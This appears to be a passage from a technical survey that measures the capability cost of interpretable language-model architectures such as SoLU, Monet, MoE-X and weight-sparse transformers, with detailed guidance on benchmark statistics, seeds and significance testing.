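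A continuous score can show a difference between two models even when both answer incorrectly. For small models, the Olmo 3 team uses bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose an ordinary model and an interpretable one both answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, so both score zero for accuracy. If the ordinary model gave "Canberra" a probability of 1/256, it scores 8 bits over 8 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the interpretable model gave it 1/1,024, it scores 10 bits over 8 bytes, or 1.25 bits per byte. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports bits per byte on 19 tasks for the same reason. The measure doesn't show when a model will start to answer correctly, so researchers still need accuracy for larger models.

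Prompt format affects scores too. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter. In the completion format, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. OLMES, an evaluation standard that the OPEN-1B team followed for most of its tests, runs both and keeps the better score. Keeping the better score is sensible for measuring a model's knowledge, but it could hide damage to recall that lowers only the multiple-choice score. A paper on capability loss should report scores in both formats for both models.

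### Equal tuning

Developers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training. If they tune these settings more carefully for one model than for the other, the resulting difference in performance can look like an effect of the design.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how much tuning can affect a comparison. Several groups had claimed that their new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, trained models up to twice as fast as the standard one. Wen and colleagues doubled the standard optimizer's speed on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate in a common recipe. After careful tuning of all the optimizers, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, and the speedup was only about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings also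 changed during training as the learning rate fell, so only finished runs gave a fair comparison.

In optimizer research, a poorly tuned baseline makes the new method look better than it is. Interpretability research may have the opposite bias, because researchers often train the new model with settings taken from an ordinary one. The SoLU models, for example, used the baseline's hyperparameters without further tuning, and Elhage and colleagues note that this probably underestimates the models' performance.

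The risk of mistaking poor tuning for an effect of the design is greatest for weight-sparse models. In *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) found that the best learning rate shifts as sparsity increases, and warned that standard settings can lead to "inconclusive or even reversed findings". With 99.2% of the weights removed, adjusting the learning rate and starting weights to the share of weights that remained reduced the loss by 11.9% compared with the standard settings. A researcher who had kept those settings would have attributed the whole difference to sparsity.

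Frantar and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion and used the same settings for compressed and ordinary models, but the test they show compares ordinary weights with weights stored in 3 bits, not sparse ones. The safest policy is to give both models the same number of tuning runs over the same range of settings and to report that number.

### Repeated training runs

Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, varying the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. Changing the seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, and by up to 9 points on a test of finding facts in documents. A gap of 5 points on the second test could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning results also vary between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this variation was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 points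 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

Average scores vary less between runs than scores on a single task, so measuring the cost on one task may take more runs than measuring the average cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a preliminary stage of training on artificial text improves a 3-billion-parameter model. Over three seeds, the ordinary model's average score varied by 0.5 points. For pairs of models with the same seed, the gain from the extra stage varied even less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a single test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so one run could have given the wrong sign.

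Repeating a large training run is expensive, but the last few checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single run can show which benchmarks are noisy with little extra computation. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. One model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points in its last 30 checkpoints. A claim about a particular design still needs repeated runs.

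The Olmo 3 team used this method to decide which tests to keep. They dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no test where models tended to switch between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output, but left it out of the average because it was noisy and measured a distinct skill. For studying capability loss, keeping a noisy test outside the average is better than dropping it, since it may be the test that the design affects.

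### Measuring interpretability on the same checkpoint

A loss of capability is justified only if the model becomes easier to understand, so researchers should measure capability and interpretability on the same checkpoint. Most designs can be made stricter or looser. If a paper took its benchmark scores from a model with 90% of its weights removed and its interpretability results from one with 99.9% removed, it would not show that any one model achieved both. Further training can also change a model's internals, so researchers should take both measurements after the last stage of training.

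In the SoLU study, evaluators judged 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its baseline, at five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. Hiding the source was a good precaution because the evaluators were some of the paper's authors. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. With 60 neurons per model and about half of them marked interpretable, the difference between a SoLU model and its baseline at one size has a standard error of about 9 points, so only differences above about 18 points are clearly more than chance. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly and several when it responds weakly.

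Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability and loss in the same runs. Some of their interpretability measures, such as how much of a prediction passes through concepts, have no equivalent in an ordinary model. A paper should include at least one interpretability measure that applies to both kinds of model.

### How many questions are enough?

Benchmark questions are a sample of the questions researchers could have asked, so another set would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this uncertainty. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions.

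If two such models answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.2 points. If they answer the same questions, the researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. The result is 0 when both models are right or both are wrong, and +1 or −1 when only one is right. If the models disagree on a share d of the n questions and have nearly equal accuracy, the standard error is √(d/n). If they disagree on 20%, that is √(0.20/1,000), or 1.4 points. This paired comparison is more precise because questions that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise.

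To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

questions, where v is the variance of the difference on one question. For a paired test with 20% disagreement and a difference of one point, this gives 7.85 × 0.20/0.01², or about 15,700 questions.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At 50% accuracy, this implies that the two models disagree on about 25% of questions, slightly more than the 20% in the example.

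| Comparison at 50% accuracy | Standard error, 1,000 questions | Gap detected with 80% power, 1,000 questions | Questions needed for a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 2.2 points | 6.3 points | 39,200 |
| Same questions, 20% disagreement | 1.4 points | 4.0 points | 15,700 |
| Same questions, 25% disagreement | 1.6 points | 4.4 points | 19,600 |

Many benchmarks are too small to detect a drop of a few points. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the smallest detectable gap is almost 10 points if two models disagree on 20% of the problems. Researchers can detect smaller gaps by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results, which reduces the noise from random sampling. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the difference needed for significance on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4. When the answer is a single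 token, researchers can eliminate sampling noise by scoring the probability of the correct token.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems. In one of Miller's measurements, the standard error was 0.86 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.62 points when correctly adjusted, so the 2,500 questions were worth about 700 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

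None of these formulas includes variation between training runs. If s is the standard deviation of a score between seeds and k is the number of runs of each design, the total standard error is roughly

√(d/n + 2s²/k)

With 1,000 questions, 20% disagreement and a seed deviation of one point, this gives 2.0 points for one run of each design and 1.6 points for three. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. Wang found that on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, models that differed only in their seed produced significant differences more often than chance would. On HellaSwag they did so less often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, a useful precaution that compares two samples from the same model. For capability cost, a researcher could compare two ordinary models with different seeds. If the analysis often shows a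 cost there, its error bars are too small.

### Several tasks at once, and claims of no cost

Testing many skills makes a false alarm more likely. The SoLU study used seven benchmarks. If a design has no effect and a researcher tests that many benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, provided the tests are independent.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes two standard corrections. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a one-point gap at the strictest threshold takes about 25,000 questions. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Either correction should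 cover every benchmark the researchers ran, including those they left out of the paper. Researchers can avoid much of the loss of statistical power by naming in advance one or two skills they expect the design to damage.

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a design didn't lower the score. With 1,000 paired questions and equal scores, the 95% interval still runs from −2.8 to +2.8 points, so a 2-point loss remains possible. To claim that any loss is unimportant, researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and show that the interval excludes losses of that size or larger. A fixed threshold, such as the 2% that *Nexus* uses to highlight benchmark gains, doesn't account for the number of questions or runs.

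### A reporting table

The table below is filled in with invented numbers for the 1-billion-parameter example. A paper would repeat the last five rows for every task.

| Entry | Ordinary model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (non-zero) | 1B (1B) | 1B (1B) |
| Training tokens | 20B | 20B |
| Relative compute per answer | 1 | 1.04 |
| Tuning runs / training seeds | 12 / 3 | 12 / 3 |
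| Average loss (nats) | 2.65 | 2.70 |
| Effective size multiplier | 1 | 0.79 |
| Relative compute for equal loss | 1 | 1.59 |
| Neurons with one clear meaning, same checkpoints | 99 of 300 | 156 of 300 |
| **Recall from the prompt: 1,000 questions, chance 20%** | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| Bits per byte on correct answers | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy when matched on average loss | 52.0% | 47.0% |
| Difference at equal parameters and data (95% interval) | – | −6.0 points (−9.2 to −2.8) |
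| p-value after correction for seven tasks | – | 0.002 |

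## What do changes to the feed-forward layers cost?

SoLU is the oldest of the designs that change the feed-forward layer, and its 2022 test is still the largest, with models of up to about 50 billion parameters. The later designs described here have been tested only on models of up to about 4 billion.

### How SoLU works

An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately. GeLU, a common choice, multiplies a neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on x. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, multiplies it by a number that depends on the whole layer:

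SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The softmax values add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input takes most of the total and leaves little for the others. The first three rows below are examples from the SoLU paper, which rounds the outputs to whole numbers where possible.

| Inputs to four neurons | Softmax values | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
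| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 each | 0.5 each |

The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, which we can use as a measure of strength. SoLU reduces their lengths to 3.8 and 1. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This pushes training toward giving important features their own neurons.

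### What happened to loss and benchmark scores

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, using the same hyperparameters for both models in a pair. Each size had roughly four times the parameters of the one before. Models with SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, reaching the same loss would therefore take two to four times as much compute.

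The researchers then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, a standard component that shifts and rescales a list of numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With it, the effective size multiplier stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 at every size, and was 1.01 for the largest model. In most cases the difference in loss was at most 0.01 nats, and training slowed by less than 1%. A change of random seed alone might produce a 5% difference in effective size, and Elhage and colleagues consider the differences more likely than not to be noise.

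The researchers also ran seven benchmarks, because a model with nearly the same loss could still be worse at some tasks: LAMBADA, ARC, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, TriviaQA and a set of arithmetic problems. The SoLU models and the ordinary models scored about the same on most of them. The ordinary models did better on TriviaQA and the SoLU models did better on arithmetic, but the researchers saw no systematic trend.

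"Softmax Linear Units" reports no repeated runs and no error bars. Its results are good evidence against a large, general loss of ability, which would have appeared on most of the tests. They are weak evidence that SoLU damages knowledge of facts or helps with arithmetic, because one or two gaps in seven tests can easily be due to chance. A few more runs at one of the smaller sizes could have shown whether those gaps were real, with little extra compute. None of the seven benchmarks tests code, multi-step mathematics or finding a fact in a long text.

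### How much easier were the neurons to interpret?

In the blinded ratings of models with 1 to 40 layers, evaluators found a clear meaning for about 35% of neurons in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%.

Pooling the four smaller sizes gives 240 neurons of each kind and a gain of 25 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance can't explain it. The gain at 64 layers is 9 points, about one standard error from zero. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this gain is smaller because large models' neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator can't recognise in a minute or two, or because something about deep models weakens SoLU's effect. But the 16-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 10, so it might also be due to chance.

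Some of the improvement came from the extra LayerNorm. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm and an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. One evaluator marked about 20% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40% and 60%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak activations.

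### Does the LayerNorm let superposition back in?

SoLU discourages superposition by shrinking features that are spread over several neurons, but LayerNorm can undo this. For example, a layer of eight neurons might have two features of equal strength, one with its own neuron and the other spread over four. The table shows the length of the layer's output when each feature is active alone.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four |
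|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 4 |
| After SoLU | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| After LayerNorm | 2.8 | 2.8 |

LayerNorm rescales every list of neuron values to the same overall size, so the spread feature reaches the next part of the model at full strength. Anyone who examines the neurons before the LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, sees only four small values that are easy to overlook. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features, in which features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are active and spread features have a large effect only when none of the others is present.

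One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that unrelated text accounted for a much larger share of the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. This would be expected if the LayerNorm were restoring hidden features, but the check was informal and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after.

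If the suspicion is right, much of the gain in interpretability could be illusory. The model would still depend on features in superposition, and these would be harder to find than in an ordinary model. Researchers who saw a tidy set of neurons could wrongly conclude that they had understood everything. The blinded ratings couldn't detect this problem because they used only each neuron's strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later doubted the measure for this reason, particularly for designs such as SoLU that act directly on strong activations.

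"Softmax Linear Units" still presents SoLU as an improvement. It reports that its team had made almost no progress with neurons in early layers before SoLU, but quickly found some with clear meanings in SoLU models, including three that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. These findings support the view that SoLU helps with interpretability, but they don't answer the objection about cost. If performance recovered because superposition returned, the near-zero cost applies to a model that still has superposition, and the cost of removing superposition is closer to the original 30% to 50%.

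That estimate may be too high. The researchers first added the LayerNorm because they thought SoLU's small outputs were making training harder, and they never tuned the models without it, so some of the penalty may come from poor training. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to tune a SoLU model without the LayerNorm and measure how much the same LayerNorm helps an ordinary model.

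An outside test was less favourable to SoLU. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) trained 8-layer models on the written moves of chess games. Chess makes it possible to check what neurons detect, because we know whether each of the 12 kinds of piece is on each of the 64 squares. The paper found the neuron that best detected each of these 768 facts and averaged the detection scores, where 1 is perfect. SoLU scored 0.306 and an ordinary model 0.356. A second measure was how well the whole board could be rebuilt from neurons that are right at least 95% of the time. On this, SoLU scored 0.343 and the ordinary model 0.608. SoLU's loss was also slightly higher, at 0.216 against 0.213.

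In this test, SoLU slightly reduced the model's performance and made it harder to interpret. The measures are stricter than the human ratings because they count a neuron's errors on all positions, not only those where it responds most strongly. But the models were small, the comparison covered one layer, and features of a chess position may not behave like features of language.

### Signed quadratic shrink

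A second way to make a feed-forward layer readable is to simplify its mathematics until researchers can work out what it does from the weights alone. A gated linear unit computes two weighted sums for each neuron, passes one through an activation function called the gate, and multiplies the results. Without the gate the layer is bilinear, and each output, ignoring constant terms, has the form

xᵀAx = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

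where the matrix A comes from the weights, and vᵢ and λᵢ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and λᵢ shows how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. Researchers can calculate both without running the model on any data.

Bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than gated ones and learn more slowly. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to fix this with a mild gate, signed quadratic shrink:

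σ(x) = (x − 0.01 · sgn(x)) / (1 + 0.5|x|)

Here sgn(x) is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. Small inputs pass through almost unchanged, so the layer stays close to bilinear, while the outputs for large inputs level off towards 2 or −2. The researchers compared five gates on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), and on TinyStories (simple children's stories). For each dataset, the models had the same architecture and training settings. The table shows results at the end of training.

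| Gate | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | TinyStories loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 97.89% | 86.81% | 1.9061 |
| SwiGLU | 97.80% | 86.77% | 1.9042 |
| ReLU | 97.70% | 84.22% | 1.9021 |
| None (bilinear) | 97.80% | 84.61% | 1.9065 |
| Signed quadratic shrink | 97.85% | 86.16% | 1.9020 |

On images of clothes, the bilinear layer scored 2.2 points lower than GELU, and the new gate recovered most of that loss. On digits, the bilinear layer scored almost as well as GELU, so there was little to recover. The image results are averages over five runs, so the improvement on clothes is probably real.

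The language result is much less informative. The new gate had the lowest loss, but all five losses were within 0.005 nats of one another, less than the variation between random seeds in the small models discussed earlier. Even the bilinear layer had no clear disadvantage on TinyStories, so the experiment couldn't show that the new gate removes one. The models had only four layers and wrote barely coherent stories. Abohwo and Mosen must also have averaged loss and perplexity in different ways, because the perplexities they report don't equal e raised to the power of the losses.

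They studied interpretability only in the image models, where the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer (1 means the same direction). But any gate makes the equation above inexact, and nobody has shown how good an approximation it would be in a useful language model.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reports a design that lowers perplexity while simplifying the layer. It starts from the mixture of experts, a layer divided into many separate networks, called experts, of which the model uses only a few on each token. Schug shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. A gating network chooses 8 neurons in each of 16 groups and gives each one a weight gᵢ. For an input z, the layer's output is then

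Σ gᵢ · outᵢ · (inᵢ · z)

where inᵢ and outᵢ are the neuron's input and output weights, and the sum runs over the 128 chosen neurons. The largest models have about 200,000 neurons in each layer, so they use less than 0.1% of them on any token. Choosing among so many would normally be slow, but the gating network computes two lists of 112 scores per group, and each of the 12,544 neurons in the group takes the sum of one score from each list.

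Once the gating network has computed the gating weights for a token, the rest of the layer is linear. Those weights specify exactly what the layer did to the token, so a researcher can compare how the layer processed two tokens by comparing their gating weights.

Schug compared the design with two ordinary feed-forward layers and two kinds of mixture of experts at four compute budgets, training models of several sizes at each. At equal compute, the new layers gave lower perplexity than ordinary ones and were competitive with the other mixtures of experts. The simplification itself helped, since putting an activation function back at the largest budget raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, increasing the loss by 0.13 to 0.15 nats.

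Schug matched the models on the number of operations, but not on parameters, memory or training time. At equal compute, the sparse models usually have many more parameters, and they may also train more slowly on current chips. The new design was at a disadvantage in one respect, because Schug chose the learning rate and other settings using an ordinary model. The compute budgets were also small. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would take about 20 times as much compute as the largest budget tested.

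The comparison uses only perplexity, so we can't say which tasks improved or got worse. A test of rare facts would probably be the most useful addition, because researchers think the feed-forward layers store most of a model's knowledge.

The evidence on interpretability comes from a separate four-layer model trained on children's stories. In one layer, character names activated similar groups of neurons, and pronouns activated groups close to them. Schug also took prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about another noun. This shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and strongest at the noun itself. Without the same analysis of an ordinary model, it is hard to say how much easier the new layer is to understand.

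### Layers made of many small experts

An ordinary mixture of experts may be easier to interpret than a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) tested how well single neurons could detect concepts. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixtures of experts, while dense models needed several together. Developers already use mixtures of experts because they are efficient, so this improvement would require no extra trade-off. Some designs try to improve interpretability further.

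#### Monet

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives every layer 262,144 experts so that each can specialise in one subject. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so the model stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and builds an expert from each possible pair. In the horizontal version, one half holds an expert's input weights and the other its output weights. In the vertical version, each half holds part of both.

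They trained both versions at three sizes, along with ordinary Llama-style models, on 100 billion tokens with the same settings. They tested each model on eight benchmarks, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with five. The first two columns of scores below show results for the largest models with no examples. The last two columns show the mean difference from the ordinary models, in points, across all three sizes, with and without examples.

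| Benchmark | Ordinary, 3.8B | Vertical Monet, 4.1B | Mean difference, vertical | Mean difference, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.8% | 60.4% | −1.9 | −4.8 |
| ARC | 57.8% | 54.7% | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.4% | 38.9% | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| MMLU | 39.4% | 38.0% | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| WinoGrande | 57.1% | 55.7% | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| PIQA | 76.0% | 75.1% | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| SIQA | 42.6% | 43.7% | −0.4 | −1.4 |
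| OpenBookQA | 41.2% | 42.4% | −0.4 | −2.9 |

Park and colleagues call these results competitive, and the vertical version's average loss of about one point is small but consistent. Both versions scored lower than the ordinary model on HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU at every size, with and without examples in the prompt. No benchmark improved on average, although the largest vertical model scored about a point higher than the ordinary model on SIQA and OpenBookQA when the prompt had no examples. Monet models had 8% to 10% more parameters than the ordinary ones, so comparing models closer in size would probably show a slightly larger loss.

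The benchmarks differ in how well they detect losses. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a drop of 2 points is about four standard errors if two models disagree on a quarter of the questions. OpenBookQA has only 500, and the vertical version's result there ranged from 3.0 points worse to 2.6 points better. MMLU has a floor effect. The largest ordinary model scored 14.4 points above chance, so a drop of 1.4 points removed about a tenth of its measurable ability, compared with about 4% for the same drop on HellaSwag. Each model was trained only once, and none of the eight benchmarks tests arithmetic, code or recall from a long text.

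In return, the experts let researchers remove knowledge selectively. In a version trained on code, deleting the experts for one programming language lowered the share of problems solved in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points, and in five others by less than 2 points on average. Adding a post-hoc tool to an ordinary model can lower performance far more than building in the experts does. When the team ran Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders in place of its feed-forward outputs, its average on the eight benchmarks fell from 57.1% to 47.3%.

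#### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues, who ran the chess test, designed a mixture of experts called MoE-X. Each layer has eight experts and uses the two it predicts will have the fewest active neurons. The experts use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero.

On chess, with the number of active parameters matched, MoE-X had a loss of 0.211, against 0.213 for the ordinary model. It averaged 0.428 on detecting pieces and scored 0.840 on reconstructing the board, compared with the ordinary model's 0.356 and 0.608. The two Monet versions did worse than the ordinary model on both measures, although their loss was slightly lower. However, MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model, which gave it an advantage. When it was trained from scratch, its board score was only 0.657, and further training raised the dense model's score to 0.674.

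On language, Yang and colleagues emphasise that MoE-X has a lower perplexity than GPT-2. That comparison is uneven because the small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token and the small GPT-2 uses 124 million. A fairer baseline is the Switch Transformer with the same number and size of experts.

| Test text | Switch, small | MoE-X, small | Difference (nats) | Switch, medium | MoE-X, medium | Difference (nats) |
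|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 18.36 | 19.42 | +0.06 | 15.43 | 14.78 | −0.04 |
| LAMBADA | 27.63 | 28.11 | +0.02 | 20.82 | 21.34 | +0.02 |
| WikiText-103 | 45.22 | 43.80 | −0.03 | 35.41 | 35.01 | −0.01 |
| WikiText-2 | 38.90 | 42.58 | +0.09 | 34.71 | 35.16 | +0.01 |

MoE-X did worse on LAMBADA and WikiText-2 at both model sizes and better on WikiText-103. We shouldn't read this as a change in skills. The two WikiText collections use the same test articles and differ only in which rare words they replace with a placeholder, so a difference that changes sign between them is better evidence of noise than of an effect of the design. All of these results are perplexities on general text, with no separate tests of knowledge or reasoning.

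#### Mixture of Decoders

In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) train a more interpretable layer to reproduce the outputs of a layer in a finished model. The new layer, a Mixture of Decoders, has tens of thousands of experts that share one matrix of output weights. The experts differ only in how much they scale each coordinate of the result, so each needs few parameters of its own but can still carry out a rich transformation.

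The Mixture of Decoders and transcoders both imitate a feed-forward layer, but transcoders allow only a few neurons to be active at once. In four models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, replacing the original layer with a Mixture of Decoders gave a lower loss than replacing it with a transcoder with the same number of parameters, at every level of sparsity tested. The Mixture of Decoders' experts were about as good as a transcoder's neurons at detecting topics.

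The two replacement layers have the same number of parameters as each other, but not as the original layer. In GPT-2, the replacement has 37.7 million parameters and the original has about 4.7 million, so the model needs a layer eight times as large to stay close to its old performance. The "sacrifice" in the title refers to next-token loss, which Oldfield and colleagues use for their main comparison. A replacement layer that introduces small errors on rare facts could still score well on this measure.

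## What does removing or separating connections cost?

The designs in the previous section change how neurons behave but keep the connections between them. Other designs remove most of the connections or split them into separate channels, so that researchers can trace a prediction through the few that remain. The most extreme design needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar capability.

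### How to train a weight-sparse transformer

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe small transformers that they trained at OpenAI with most of the weights set to exactly zero. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the first author of the survey discussed earlier.) They compare these with dense models, meaning ordinary ones in which nearly every weight is non-zero. Each training step has two parts:

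1. The optimizer updates all the weights as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In every weight matrix, the program keeps a fixed fraction of the weights, choosing those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero.

If a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the program kept half, 0.9 and −1.2 would survive. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough to displace another. The fraction of weights kept starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The team also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be non-zero. They made one exception to weight sparsity, a full table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't have to store this.

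The models learned only from Python code written by two OpenAI language models. Most have eight layers and process at most 256 tokens at a time.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it must decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. In another, it must identify whether a variable holds a string or a set (an unordered collection), which determines what code can follow the variable's name.

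For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task alone with a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The program learned which nodes to delete and replaced each deleted node's activation with its average over the training text. The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them, called edges, are the circuit.

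Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same average loss. Deleting only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on that circuit's task, so the model depends on those nodes.

### The circuit that closes a quotation

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for double marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

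1. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, record single and double marks in different channels of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read those channels. One is active on either kind of mark. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
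4. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 edges in the whole model, so a researcher could check everything else they do. Other circuits have more edges. The main channels for counting brackets have 283, and the parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took about a day each.

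### Why it takes so much more compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. The main reason is that scattered zeros do little to speed up computation on current chips. If only 1 in 1,000 weights is non-zero, a model with 10 million non-zero weights has matrices with 10 billion entries, and a chip that handles them in the usual way multiplies all 10 billion.

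Skipping the zeros is hard because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. The other processing units can work on scattered weights, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform about 60 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the tensor cores. The researchers found these units faster overall only when less than 1% of the weights were non-zero. The chips also support a regular pattern in which at least two of every four weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

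Training also takes extra compute and memory. Choosing which weights to keep requires an update for every weight, including the zeros, and the optimizer stores running averages for all of them. Many neurons become inactive during training, which wastes compute.

The team thinks better software and training methods could make sparse models considerably more efficient, but still not as efficient as dense ones. Even a chip built for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, leaving less room for arithmetic than on a chip built for dense blocks.

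If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to the size of its matrices, a model that needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute has an effective size multiplier of 0.001 to 0.01. SoLU with its LayerNorm had a multiplier close to 1. If we count only non-zero weights, a model that keeps 1 in 1,000 of its weights would have a multiplier of 1 to 10.

### What happens as the models grow?

Setting more weights to zero raised average loss and made circuits smaller when the total number of weights was fixed. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowered the loss and also made circuits smaller. A larger sparse model can therefore be more capable and easier to interpret than a smaller one, but each increase in width adds zeros that the chip still has to process.

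The trend may also stop. Gao and colleagues struggled to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and longer training lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. Barez and colleagues list unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the method's main limitations.

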